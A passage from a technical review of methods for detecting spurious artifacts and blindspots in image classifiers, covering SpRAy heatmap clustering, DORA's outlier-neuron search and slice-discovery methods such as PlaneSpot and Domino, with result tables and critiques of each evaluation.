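Anders and colleagues also tested whether a method designed to find trojans could find artifacts without heatmaps. The method flags pictures whose activations stand out from those of others with the same label. They added a small patch to a tenth of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, and relabelled them as airplanes. The method found these photographs with an AUC of 1.0. When they instead put the patch on a quarter of the real airplanes, the AUC was barely above 0.5. A relabelled frog stands out because only the patch fits its label, while a patched airplane still looks like an airplane. The network trained on patched airplanes may also have learned the patch less well, since it could recognise airplanes without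 it.

### From generated squares to ovarian follicles

In the MNIST examples, a fifth or half of a digit's pictures carried the artifact, and the horse tag was about as common. Delzer and Bender made the test harder by imitating medical settings where data are scarce and an artifact matches the class label almost perfectly. They wanted SpRAy to label every picture by whether it had the artifact, because many methods for correcting a model need such labels. They knew of no other broadly suitable way to get these labels except by hand.

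Each task has two classes, and the artifact has two values, such as a dark or bright background, which makes four groups of pictures. In the symmetric version of a dataset, 98% of one class has one value and 98% of the other class has the other. With 1,000 pictures, this gives two majority groups of 490 and two minority groups of 10. Each minority group has 8 pictures for training and 2 for validation. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values and the other is split 98 to 2, so there is only one minority group.

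*Squares* consists of generated images of a small square on a plain background. The model predicts the square's brightness, and the background's brightness is the artifact. Two datasets come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In one, the model predicts whether the person is smiling, and Delzer and Bender added a watermark to every picture, usually a bolder one on smiling faces. In the other, it predicts whether the person is blond, and gender is the confounder. Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of healthy tissue and of tissue with breast cancer metastases, taken at different hospitals. Delzer and Bender used two hospitals, whose images have a pinker or more purple tint.

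The fifth dataset contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, used as collected. The model has to tell early, "primordial" follicles from growing ones. The correct criterion is the number and arrangement of cell layers, but most growing follicles are also large. Size is a less clear-cut artifact than a watermark because it tends to correlate with growth for biological reasons, though it doesn't define the stage. About 17% of the primordial follicles are large and 20% of the growing ones are small, so the natural correlation is much weaker than a 98-to-2 split.

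The follicles are the only case where both the misleading feature and the strength of its correlation are natural. The tint in Camelyon17 is natural, but Delzer and Bender chose how often it matches the diagnosis. They also chose how often gender matches hair colour, although the two already correlate in the original photographs.

They trained one network per dataset version and measured its accuracy in each of the four groups. The average of these accuracies counts every group equally, however few pictures it has. The results for the symmetric versions and the follicles serve as an uptake check:

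| Dataset | Artifact | Ordinary validation accuracy (%) | Test accuracy, average of groups (%) | Test accuracy, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background brightness | 97.5 | 51.1 | 1.8 |
| Smiling | Boldness of watermark | 94.0 | 51.3 | 7.3 |
| Blond | Gender | 92.0 | 72.7 | 38.2 |
| Camelyon17 | Tint from hospital | 99.0 | 55.3 | 9.2 |
| Follicles | Size | 89.3 | 72.5 | 48.1 |

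The tissue model scored 99% on its validation images but little better than chance on a balanced test. For three of the five datasets, the model relied almost entirely on the artifact. It relied less on gender, probably because a person's gender is harder to recognise from a face than a watermark is to detect, and neural networks tend to rely on simpler features.

### How many minority pictures SpRAy found

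Delzer and Bender report how large each of SpRAy's groups was and what share of it was correct. The counts in this table follow from those figures:

| Dataset version | Minority pictures found | Other pictures wrongly placed in a minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 19 of 20 | 2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 13 of 20 | 29 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | No usable labels | – |
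| Blond, both versions | No usable labels | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 8 of 10 in the cancer class, no usable labels for healthy tissue | 3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 9 of 10 | 2 |

SpRAy performed much worse on the photographs than on the generated squares. On the symmetric smiling faces, it marked 30 unsmiling people as having a bold watermark, but only 6 of them did. On the asymmetric tissue images, it did well on the minority group but mislabelled about a third of the healthy images. The healthy images were evenly divided between the hospitals, so group size can't explain those errors.

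For the follicles, about 88% of SpRAy's labels were right overall and 63% in the worst group. Assuming that every primordial follicle is small and every growing one is large would have been right for about 82%. Unlike this rule, SpRAy's labels contained information about the minority groups, but the improvement was modest.

These figures are probably better than someone who didn't already know the artifact would achieve. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the coordinates and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. They tried different network layers, numbers of eigenvectors and plotting methods, and they knew which artifact they were looking for. They doubt that a practitioner without this knowledge could reproduce their results.

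The choice of layer mattered most. SpRAy can cluster the relevances of neurons inside the network instead of pixel relevances, which helps when two features overlap in the picture. The brightness of the squares' background separated best at a middle layer, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last two layers before the output. Anders and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on ImageNet, where borders and laptop lids separated best at the input and bare upper bodies deeper in the network. A user can't choose a layer from this pattern without knowing what the artifact is. The heatmaps' appearance isn't a reliable guide either, because some poor-looking heatmaps of the squares produced good clusters, while clear heatmaps of the faces often didn't.

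On the other hand, labelling every picture is harder than discovering the artifact. When 98% of smiling people have a bold watermark, a person might notice it on the first few heatmaps without needing the minority group. Delzer and Bender's counts therefore measure how well SpRAy prepares data for correction. They don't measure whether a person could discover the artifact from the clusters.

### Why gender and tiny groups are hard to separate

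SpRAy works when the heatmaps within a group resemble each other and differ from those of other groups. A bright background reliably produces such heatmaps. Gender involves hair, chin, eyebrows, make-up and beards, and a model may use different features in different pictures, so the heatmaps of two women can differ as much as those of a woman and a man. The watermark is simple, but every picture has one and only its boldness varies, so the heatmaps may highlight the same corner in both groups. That may be why SpRAy did poorly on the smiling faces after doing well on the horse tag, which is either present or absent.

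A small group makes this worse. SpRAy analyses one class at a time, so it has to find 10 pictures among 500. Each of the 10 has only nine possible neighbours in its own group. If the graph links every heatmap to more than nine neighbours, or if the 10 pictures vary a lot, some links must lead to the majority, and the eigenvectors no longer separate the groups cleanly.

Small datasets also contain correlations that nobody planned. A few images in Camelyon17 have a black bar across part of them. In the symmetric version, all of these happened to show healthy tissue, and SpRAy grouped the healthy images by the bar instead of the tint. With the pictures of blond and non-blond people, it often grouped by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count both results as failures because they were looking for the planned artifact, but for someone looking for unknown artifacts, they may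 count as successes. Testing whether the models depended on these features would require editing the pictures, for example by adding the bar to cancerous tissue, which Delzer and Bender left outside their study. As in other semi-controlled tests, such reports can't simply be counted as false alarms.

### Correcting models with imperfect labels

Delzer and Bender used SpRAy's labels with four correction methods on the five models for which it had produced a usable set. They compared the results with those from the true labels. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group. Group DRO trains the whole network with more weight on groups where the error is high. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both use a concept activation vector for the artifact. P-ClArC removes the vector's direction from the activations, and RR-ClArC retrains the model with a penalty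 for sensitivity to that direction.

Each cell gives the average group accuracy on the test set, with true labels first and SpRAy's labels second.

| Dataset version | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
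| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

SpRAy's labels gave worse results than the true labels in 14 of the 20 comparisons, better results in 5 and the same result in 1, and were about 3 percentage points worse on average. Single comparisons are unreliable, though, because chance differences in training and selection can evidently be about as large as most of the effects in the table. On the symmetric squares, RR-ClArC did 7 points better with SpRAy's labels, even though they were almost identical to the true ones. On the asymmetric squares, where the labels were also nearly perfect, P-ClArC did 9 points worse.

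On Camelyon17, SpRAy's labels did more harm in the worst group than the averages suggest. DFR, Group DRO and P-ClArC each improved average accuracy by about 6 points with true labels, but only by 1 to 2 points with SpRAy's. In the worst group, the uncorrected model was 42.1% accurate. Group DRO raised this to 75.6% with true labels but lowered it to 38.6% with SpRAy's. The two ClArC methods also improved the worst group with true labels and left it below 42.1% with SpRAy's. A developer who used SpRAy's labels with one of these three methods could have made this cancer classifier less accurate for the patients it already served worst, while the average rose slightly.

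Better labels would not solve everything, because even with true labels the methods had very few minority pictures to learn from. DFR's balanced training set had only 32 pictures (8 from each group) for every dataset except the follicles. The model usually classified all 32 correctly before the correction began, so DFR had almost no error to learn from. DFR gained 10 points with true labels on the follicles, where it had 93 pictures per group.

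### Choosing a model with two validation pictures

Each correction method has settings, such as the layer at which to remove the artifact, which developers choose by testing on the validation set. Delzer and Bender chose them by average group accuracy instead of ordinary accuracy. But the accuracy of a group with two pictures can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one picture shifts the average over four groups by 12.5 points, more than most of the corrections achieved on real photographs and tissue.

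A model that correctly classifies only 30% of a minority group has a 9% chance of getting both validation pictures right. P-ClArC had at least 52 combinations of settings (13 layers, two classes and two ways of computing the vector). If 52 such models made independent errors, the chance that at least one got both pictures right would be over 99%. In practice their errors overlap, so the chance is smaller, but searching many settings still favours models that got both right by chance. A good model with 90% accuracy in the group has a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two pictures. This problem affected DFR and Group DRO less because they had few settings to choose from.

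Delzer and Bender saw the effect on the asymmetric blond faces. P-ClArC scored highest on the validation set when it removed the artifact's direction at the first layer, but it did best on the test set when it removed the direction at the sixth. A developer needs around 100 pictures from a group to estimate its accuracy to within about 5 percentage points (one standard error). If the group makes up 1% of the dataset, that requires a validation set of 10,000 pictures instead of 200.

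Wrong labels in the validation set do additional damage. On the smiling faces, RR-ClArC reached only 57.0% with SpRAy's labels, against 68.7% with the true ones. Yet one of the 20 models with the highest validation scores would have done about as well as the best model trained with true labels. The noisy labels were good enough to train that model, but the mislabelled validation pictures led Delzer and Bender to choose another. For the follicles, choosing an RR-ClArC model by SpRAy's labels was about as good as choosing at random, even though every group had more than two validation pictures.

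One method in the study, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, does not use group labels. An image generator edits each picture until the model changes its answer, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed as well. If only the artifact has changed, the method adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label, which enlarges the minority groups. It also replaces the validation score with the share of edits in which the teacher agrees with the model. The method had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions, including 83.9% on the follicles. However, the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert and would not exist in a real application. The method did not improve results on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not tell why, because judging whether an edited tissue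 image is realistic takes expertise in pathology.

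## Finding unusual neurons, from handwritten digits to a chest X-ray model

SpRAy can find only artifacts that appear in the pictures a person gives it. Developers often lack the right pictures, because many models come from organisations that never released the training data. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) gives an example from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. One of CLIP's neurons responds to things from Star Wars. ImageNet has no Star Wars pictures, so someone who looked at the ImageNet photographs that activate this neuron most would get the wrong idea of what it detects.

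DORA (Data-agnostic Representation Analysis) compares the neurons in one layer of a model, without using any pictures, and flags the ones that behave unlike the rest. Bykov and colleagues hypothesise that these outliers include neurons that have learned artifacts. In a model that recognises objects, for example, a neuron that detects watermarks should stand out among neurons that detect fur or wheels. A person then has to examine a handful of neurons instead of hundreds.

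### From synthetic pictures to a distance

Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the picture. DORA generates pictures that make this number as high as possible. It starts from random noise and makes small changes calculated to raise the activation, repeating this several hundred times. It also shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly between changes, because otherwise the result tends to contain noise that raises the activation but means nothing to a person. Different starting noise leads to different pictures, so DORA makes several per neuron (three to five in the tests on real models).

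DORA then runs every neuron's pictures through the model and records how the other neurons respond. Suppose that neuron A's pictures give A an average activation of 10 and B an average of 1, while B's pictures give A 1 and B 10. The two response vectors are (10, 1) and (1, 10). The Extreme-Activation distance depends on the angle θ between them:

d = √((1 − cos θ) / 2)

Here cos θ is (10 × 1 + 1 × 10) / (10² + 1²) = 20/101, or about 0.20, which gives a distance of about 0.63. If the vectors were (10, 8) and (8, 10), cos θ would be 160/164 and the distance about 0.11. These neurons would respond strongly to each other's pictures, so they would probably detect similar things. Without negative activations, the distance can't exceed 0.71, the value for vectors at right angles.

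This is the pairwise version. In the layer-wise version, a neuron's vector contains the whole layer's responses to that neuron's pictures, so each vector in a layer of 512 neurons has 512 entries. Two neurons are then close if their pictures activate the same neurons to similar degrees.

Bykov and colleagues also define a version that uses real pictures. It divides a dataset into blocks and takes the picture from each block that activates the neuron most. A small distance between two neurons can itself reveal an artifact. In one ImageNet model, the outputs for "broom" and "safe" were close although the objects look nothing alike, and the pictures that activated both outputs had watermarks.

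With real pictures, one can first rescale every neuron's activations to have the same average and spread. DORA has no dataset for this, so it uses the raw values, and adding a constant to every activation changes the distance. If every activation in the first example were 10 higher, the vectors would be (20, 11) and (11, 20), and the distance would fall from 0.63 to 0.28 even though the neurons would still detect the same things. Bykov and colleagues report that the synthetic and natural versions usually gave similar angles in practice.

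They also checked whether the distances between a model's outputs match people's sense of which classes are alike. They compared the distances with three measures based on WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and one based on how words are used in text. Over eight ImageNet models, the layer-wise distance had an average correlation with these measures of 0.50 when computed with real pictures, but only 0.40 with synthetic ones, which remove the need for data. Pearson distance, which treats two neurons as close if their activations rise and fall together over a set of real pictures, reached 0.43.

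### Digits among photographs

For the controlled test, Bykov and colleagues trained a ResNet18 network jointly on Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, and MNIST, which has 10 digit classes. They treated each of the 210 outputs as a neuron and computed the distances between them. An outlier detector used only these distances to rank the outputs by how unusual they were. The AUC measures how well the ranking put the 10 digit outputs ahead of the 200 photograph outputs.

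They tried five detectors, which differ in what they count as unusual. The local outlier factor, for instance, compares how crowded the space is around a neuron with how crowded it is around the neuron's neighbours. The AUCs below are averages over 100 runs.

| Outlier detector | Pearson distance | Pairwise, real pictures | Pairwise, synthetic | Layer-wise, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
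| Feature bagging | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Isolation forest | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| One-class SVM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The mean of 0.89 for the pairwise synthetic distance is impressive for a method that uses no data, but its lead over Pearson distance is less solid than the means suggest. It did clearly better with two detectors, worse with two others and equally well with the fifth. Most of the lead comes from the local outlier factor, where Pearson distance did little better than chance. Pearson distance with a one-class SVM would have ranked the digits perfectly, though on a real model nobody can look up which detector works best.

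For the ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, Bykov and colleagues used the layer-wise distance with the local outlier factor, so the relevant AUC from the digit test is 0.87, not 0.89. At that AUC, about 26 of the 200 photograph outputs rank as more unusual than a typical digit output. The AUC also doesn't account for how many neurons a person is willing to examine. On ImageNet models, Bykov and colleagues mostly flagged the top 1%. In the digit test this would be two or three outputs, so even a perfect ranking would have missed at least seven of the ten digits.

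The digits are also easy targets, because white strokes on a black background look nothing like photographs, and the synthetic pictures for the digit outputs are visibly different from the others. The digits aren't artifacts in the usual sense, since they are classes the network was supposed to recognise and don't correlate with the label of anything else. The test shows that the method can pick out neurons with an unusual subject.

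### Watermark detectors in ImageNet models

Bykov and colleagues then applied DORA to networks that developers commonly download and adapt to their own tasks. They began with the 512 neurons in the last layer before the outputs of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. The paper reports that the detector found five outliers, but it lists six. The synthetic images for one of them, neuron 154, contained shapes resembling Chinese characters. If the neuron detects watermarks, it has probably learned an artifact, because ImageNet has no class for them.

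To check this, they copied 998 ImageNet pictures and added seven random Chinese characters to each copy at a random position. Neuron 154's activation separated the copies from the originals with an AUC of 0.94, the highest in the layer. Because the characters were random, the neuron can't have been responding to one particular word. Six neurons close to 154 also responded to the characters. None of the six had been flagged as an outlier, but anyone who examined the neighbours of a suspicious neuron would have found them.

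The AUC shows that the neuron responds to watermarks, but not that the model's decisions depend on them. Bykov and colleagues offer some evidence of a connection. When they fed the synthetic pictures for this group of neurons into the whole network, the most common answers were "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom". Anders and colleagues had already found Chinese watermarks on ImageNet's carton pictures by clustering heatmaps. However, the synthetic pictures are unlike any photograph, so a more direct test would be to add characters to ordinary photographs and count how often the network's answer changes to "carton".

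The results for the other networks were as follows.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | Share flagged | Neurons flagged | What Bykov and colleagues identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 1% | 6 | One detector of Chinese characters |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 1% | 13 | Four apparent detectors of Chinese characters |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 1% | 10 | One detector of Chinese characters (neuron 768) |
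| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 3.5% | 35 | Also a detector of Latin text (neuron 427) |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.25% | 6 | One detector of white pictures and backgrounds |

DORA flagged neuron 427 only after Bykov and colleagues loosened the threshold from 1% to 3.5%, and they don't explain why they chose 3.5%. A developer who didn't already know which neurons had learned artifacts wouldn't know whether to examine 10 neurons, 35, or 100. For CLIP, Bykov and colleagues used a stricter threshold and concluded that the other five outliers seemed to detect rare but natural concepts. CLIP's training data are far more varied than ImageNet, so CLIP presumably has many neurons that legitimately detect unusual subjects.

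CLIP also had a group of five neurons for explicit or pornographic content, none of which the outlier detector flagged. Bykov and colleagues found the group by plotting the neurons in two dimensions according to the distances between them and inspecting distinctive clusters by hand. Such a map can reveal unwanted neurons that don't count as outliers because they are close to similar ones, though it takes more work than checking a short list.

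At the 1% threshold, DORA flagged 29 neurons in the three ImageNet networks, and Bykov and colleagues identified six as text detectors. Some of the other 23 may have learned artifacts that nobody recognised. Text is unusually easy to recognise in a synthetic picture, but a person might not recognise the grey borders or mannequins' heads that Anders and colleagues also found in ImageNet. The confirmed artifacts in these networks were all text, which may reflect what people can recognise as much as what the networks had learned.

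These tests don't measure a discovery rate, but Bykov and colleagues could have approximated one for Chinese characters alone. They measured how well the neurons in a layer separated watermarked pictures from clean ones, so they could have counted the neurons above some AUC, such as 0.8, and reported what share DORA had flagged. The unflagged neighbours of neuron 154 suggest that this share would have been fairly low.

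### An output is easier to describe than a hidden neuron

The digit test used outputs, while the watermark detectors are hidden neurons, which lie between the input and the outputs. Training teaches each output to respond only to its assigned class. A hidden neuron has no assigned class, so it may respond to both text and fences, and its synthetic pictures might then contain only fences. DORA also averages the responses to a neuron's pictures, which can combine two subjects into one vector. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future research.

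A model can also spread an artifact over many neurons, so that none of them detects it well alone. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) compared single neurons with concept activation vectors, which combine all the neurons in a layer. Using networks trained on images of skin, chest X-rays and images of the digestive tract, they tested how well each method ranked images with an artifact above images without it. The vectors generally did better, even against the best single neuron for each artifact. A search for unusual neurons may therefore miss an artifact that is spread over many of them.

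To test DORA on something closer to its real task, experimenters could plant a watermark on one class of photographs and use the spurious score to confirm that the network relies on it. They could then measure which hidden neurons respond to the watermark and count how many of those DORA flags. This would give a discovery rate for the kind of neuron DORA is meant to find.

### What survived training on chest X-rays

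Medical datasets are often small, so developers commonly fine-tune a network trained on ImageNet by training it further on medical images. To test whether the watermark detectors would remain after fine-tuning, Bykov and colleagues fine-tuned the DenseNet121 on CheXpert, which has 224,316 chest X-rays for training. The choice was realistic, since the best approach to CheXpert that they knew of combined five DenseNet121 networks pre-trained on ImageNet. The fine-tuned network reached an AUC of about 0.88 on the validation X-rays.

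Fine-tuning changed all of the network's parameters, but neuron 427 still detected Latin text (AUC 0.81, down from 0.84) and neuron 768 still detected Chinese characters. DORA flagged both again in the fine-tuned network. A hospital that adapts a downloaded network may therefore get detectors for things unrelated to medicine, and it could find some of them without the original training data.

This is the paper's only experiment on a medical model. Bykov and colleagues measured the 0.81 on ImageNet photographs with added text. They did not measure whether the neuron responds to text on X-rays, which often carry letters and hospital tags but look very different from photographs. Even if it does, the fine-tuned network may not use the neuron when making a diagnosis, so the text detector's survival does not show that any diagnosis depends on text.

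Fine-tuning usually starts from the old parameters and changes them only as far as the new task requires, so the neuron might have survived only because the X-ray training didn't require removing it. Detectors for dogs' faces may have survived equally well. Comparing neuron 427 with a sample of ordinary neurons would show whether text detectors are especially persistent, but Bykov and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

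Testing for dependence would have been fairly easy. Neuron 427 is in the last layer of the feature extractor, which in a standard DenseNet121 feeds directly into the outputs. Multiplying the neuron's average activation on an X-ray by its weight for a diagnosis gives its contribution to that diagnosis's score. Developers could also set the neuron to zero, or add text to X-rays, and count how many diagnoses change. If the diagnoses stayed the same, the detector would be harmless on those X-rays, but if adding text made the model diagnose healthy patients as sick, the hospital would have a serious problem.

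### Artifacts too common to be outliers

DORA assumes that unwanted behaviour is rare within the layer. Bykov and colleagues warn that if many neurons have learned an artifact, they no longer count as anomalous and DORA may miss them. A network that depends heavily on an artifact may well have many neurons that respond to it, so in safety-critical systems DORA could do worst on the artifacts that matter most. The digit test can't reveal this problem because fewer than 5% of the outputs were digits. Repeating it with 50 or 100 classes from the second collection would show how quickly the AUC falls.

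Pahde and colleagues later tested DORA directly on a medical model, a ResNet50 they had fine-tuned on ISIC2019. This collection of skin pictures is used for detecting melanoma. Rulers and skin markers often appear beside its malignant lesions, and coloured band-aids near harmless ones. DORA's outliers included neurons for rulers and for white hair. The ruler neuron is better evidence for the method than the surviving text detector, because rulers are a natural artifact in the model's own training pictures and correlate with the diagnosis.

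It is still only one artifact, and researchers already knew about it. Pahde and colleagues had also planted a black circle, like the view through a microscope, in some of the melanoma pictures. They name rulers and hair as the outliers DORA found, while SpRAy, which they ran on the same model, found the circle. SpRAy found the rulers too, but only when it clustered the relevances of neurons inside the network. When it clustered pixel heatmaps, the pictures with rulers were scattered, probably because a ruler can lie anywhere in the picture. DORA doesn't depend on where an artifact appears, which is an advantage over clustering pixel heatmaps.

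Their other experiments support the warning about common artifacts. They planted a timestamp in images of the digestive tract and static noise in electrocardiograms, and found that such dominant artifacts may not appear clearly as outliers in a comparison of neurons. They had more success with a method that groups predictions by the combination of neurons each one relies on, since an artifact that drives many predictions can then form its own group. Artificial brightening of chest X-rays was also hard to see on a map of neurons, although SpRAy detected it easily. Brightness affects the whole picture and, like the blur that many heatmaps failed to reveal, gives a person little to recognise.

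Pahde and colleagues also point out that unusual behaviour can be clinically valid. For example, a neuron that responds to a rare kind of lesion would be an outlier, and removing it could harm the few patients who have that lesion. They recommend that medical experts examine the outliers before developers change anything.

DORA's distance measures how neurons respond but not how the model uses them. Pahde and colleagues instead compared neurons by their relevance to predictions. On the melanoma model, this flagged neurons for rulers and for a bluish tint. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) takes this approach further with a method for vision transformers, a newer type of image model. For each class, the method finds the internal concept with the most influence on the output, then reports as spurious any other concepts that seldom occur with it but still carry a large weight. Its examples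 include graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which agree with earlier work. The method also separates out concepts that often accompany the class but that the model does not rely on, which DORA's outlier list cannot do.

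## Finding groups of images a model gets wrong, from drawn shapes to photographs

Blindspot discovery, which many papers call slice discovery, starts from a model's mistakes, whereas heatmaps and comparisons of neurons start from what the model responds to. For example, some dermatologists draw on the skin beside a suspicious lesion, and a model that relies on these marks will tend to miss cancers without them. Those missed cancers form a blindspot, and someone who noticed that they all lack marks could infer that the model relies on the marks.

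Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays by looking for chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. These models often fail on collapsed lungs without a drain, where a missed diagnosis could be life-threatening. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) says a property marks a blindspot if, within one class, the error rate is much higher on images with that property than on images without it. In the X-ray example, this means comparing collapsed lungs without a drain to those with one.

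Some blindspots don't come from artifacts. Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed reported failures and identified three common causes: the group was rare in training, its training labels were often wrong, or the label correlated with something else in the image. Only the last involves an artifact. A model that misses pedestrians at night may have seen too few night scenes. An artifact can also exist without causing a visible blindspot. If every collapsed lung in the test data had a drain, a model that relied on the drain would make no mistakes for a method to group.

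### How the four methods search

PlaneSpot, Spotlight, Barlow and Domino each take a trained model and labelled images, usually ones the model did not see in training. They represent every image as a list of numbers, so that similar images lie close together, and look for regions where the model makes many errors.

PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues developed, searches one class at a time:

1. It takes each image's activations in the model's last layer before the output.
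2. A program called scvis, which biologists use to tell cell types apart, compresses these activations to two numbers while keeping similar images close together.
3. PlaneSpot rescales both numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and adds a third, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a small weight.
4. A clustering algorithm fits bell-shaped clouds to the points, and a statistical criterion sets the number of clouds.
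5. PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster of 50 images with 40 errors scores 0.8 × 40 = 32, while a cluster of 10 images that are all wrong scores 10.

Spotlight also uses the model's last hidden layer, but it doesn't divide all the images into clusters. As d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, describe it, the method places a sphere in the space of representations and gives each image the weight

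k_i = max(1 − τ‖x_i − μ‖², 0)

where x_i is the image's representation, μ is the centre of the sphere and τ sets its size. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. Spotlight moves and resizes the sphere to make the weighted average loss, Σk_iℓ_i / Σk_i, as high as possible, while keeping the total weight above a minimum. Without that minimum, the sphere would shrink onto the single worst image. Spotlight then lowers the losses in the region it has found and searches again.

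*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) introduced Barlow, which takes its features from a separate network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the image. A decision tree splits the images by whether a feature is above or below some value, and the branches with many errors become the suspected blindspots. Barlow's developers analysed training images because these gave them more errors to study, but Plumb and colleagues ran it on unseen images, as they did with the other methods.

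Domino represents images with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It fits clusters jointly to these representations, the true labels and the predictions of the model being tested, so that images in a cluster tend to look alike and share a mistake. Because CLIP represents text in the same space as images, Domino can also propose a description of each cluster.

### SpotCheck and its drawn shapes

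Plumb and colleagues used a framework called SpotCheck to generate images of squares and circles on which they could measure both the discovery rate and the false discovery rate. They created 100 configurations, each with its own dataset and model. In each dataset, 6 to 8 features vary, such as the colour of the square or the presence of text. Each model has 1 to 3 blindspots, and each blindspot is a combination of 5 to 7 features, such as a blue striped square beside text on a speckled background.

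Plumb and colleagues also needed each set of blindspots to have only one correct description. Suppose a model fails on every image that contains a circle or text. One could describe its blindspots as "circles" and "text without circles", or equally well as "text" and "circles without text". A method that returned one description would lose points if the answer key contained the other. They therefore required any two blindspots in a model to differ on at least two features.

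Both rates are calculated from blindspot precision and blindspot recall. Precision is the share of a reported group's images that lie in a true blindspot. Recall is the share of a true blindspot's images that sufficiently precise groups contain. Suppose a true blindspot contains 200 images, and a method returns two groups with no images in common. The first has 100 images, 85 of them from the blindspot, so its precision is 0.85. The second has 90 images, 60 of them from the blindspot, so its precision is 0.67. If the precision and recall thresholds are both 0.8, as in SpotCheck, only the first group counts, so recall is 85/200, or about 0.43, and the method has missed the blindspot. If both thresholds are 0.5, both groups count, so recall is 145/200, or about 0.73, and the method has found it.

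The table shows the four methods' results. The last column gives the range of each method's discovery rate on 20 other configurations as Plumb and colleagues varied that method's main setting.

| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate | Discovery rate, worst to best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.57–0.95 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.48–0.88 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.48–0.72 |
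| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.07–0.48 |

The false discovery rates exclude every model in which a method found no blindspot, so they make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Barlow's rate of 0.03, for example, leaves out the models where it found none.

The discovery rates also depend on settings that the experimenters chose by checking results against the known blindspots. PlaneSpot found 57% of the blindspots in the tuning configurations when it gave no weight to the model's confidence, and 95% when the weight was only 0.025. A developer can't tune a method this way on a real model, because its blindspots aren't known in advance. There may not be one best setting, because two versions of Spotlight had the same average of 0.88 but differed markedly in how well they found broader and narrower blindspots.

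Many failures happened because a method merged several true blindspots into one group, which a person would struggle to describe. Among the images in blindspots that PlaneSpot missed, 57% were in such merged groups. Plumb and colleagues looked at the two-dimensional plots for ten of the worst cases and could see the blindspots as separate areas in eight of them. In those eight, the representation had kept the blindspots apart, but the clustering step merged them. A person looking at the plot might have done better than the algorithm.

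### What changed with photographs

For the semi-controlled test, Plumb and colleagues used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They trained models to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and again mislabelled the training images in chosen groups. Broad blindspots contained one type of object ("zebras"), and narrow ones also depended on whether a second object was present ("elephants with people" or "bicycles without a backpack"). They lowered both thresholds to 0.5. They also ran a smaller test on OpenImages, another photograph collection, where the blindspots were types of bird. For that test, they lowered the recall threshold further, to 0.3.

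| Method | COCO, discovery rate | OpenImages, discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Domino | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Spotlight | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Barlow | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Every method did much worse on COCO than on the shapes, even though the scoring was more lenient. One likely reason is that the planted faults were weaker. On the shapes, models were wrong about nearly every image in a blindspot. On COCO, a blindspot counted as learned if the model detected the object at least 20 percentage points less often inside the group than outside it. A model that recognises 90% of other animals and 70% of zebras would count as having a zebra blindspot, even though it gets most zebras right. Errors in such a blindspot are sparser and harder to group.

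The discovery rate fell on photographs, and false alarms may have increased too, but the photographic tests don't include a false discovery rate. A developer using PlaneSpot on photographs can expect it to miss many blindspots but can't tell how many of its reports would be false alarms.

Two trends did carry over from the shapes to the COCO photographs. Methods generally found a smaller share of the blindspots when a model had more of them, and they were worse at finding narrow blindspots than broad ones. The second trend held for all four methods on COCO, though Spotlight had been an exception on the shapes. Both trends are a problem for safety-critical uses, where a model may have several faults at once and a dangerous one may affect only an unusual combination of circumstances.

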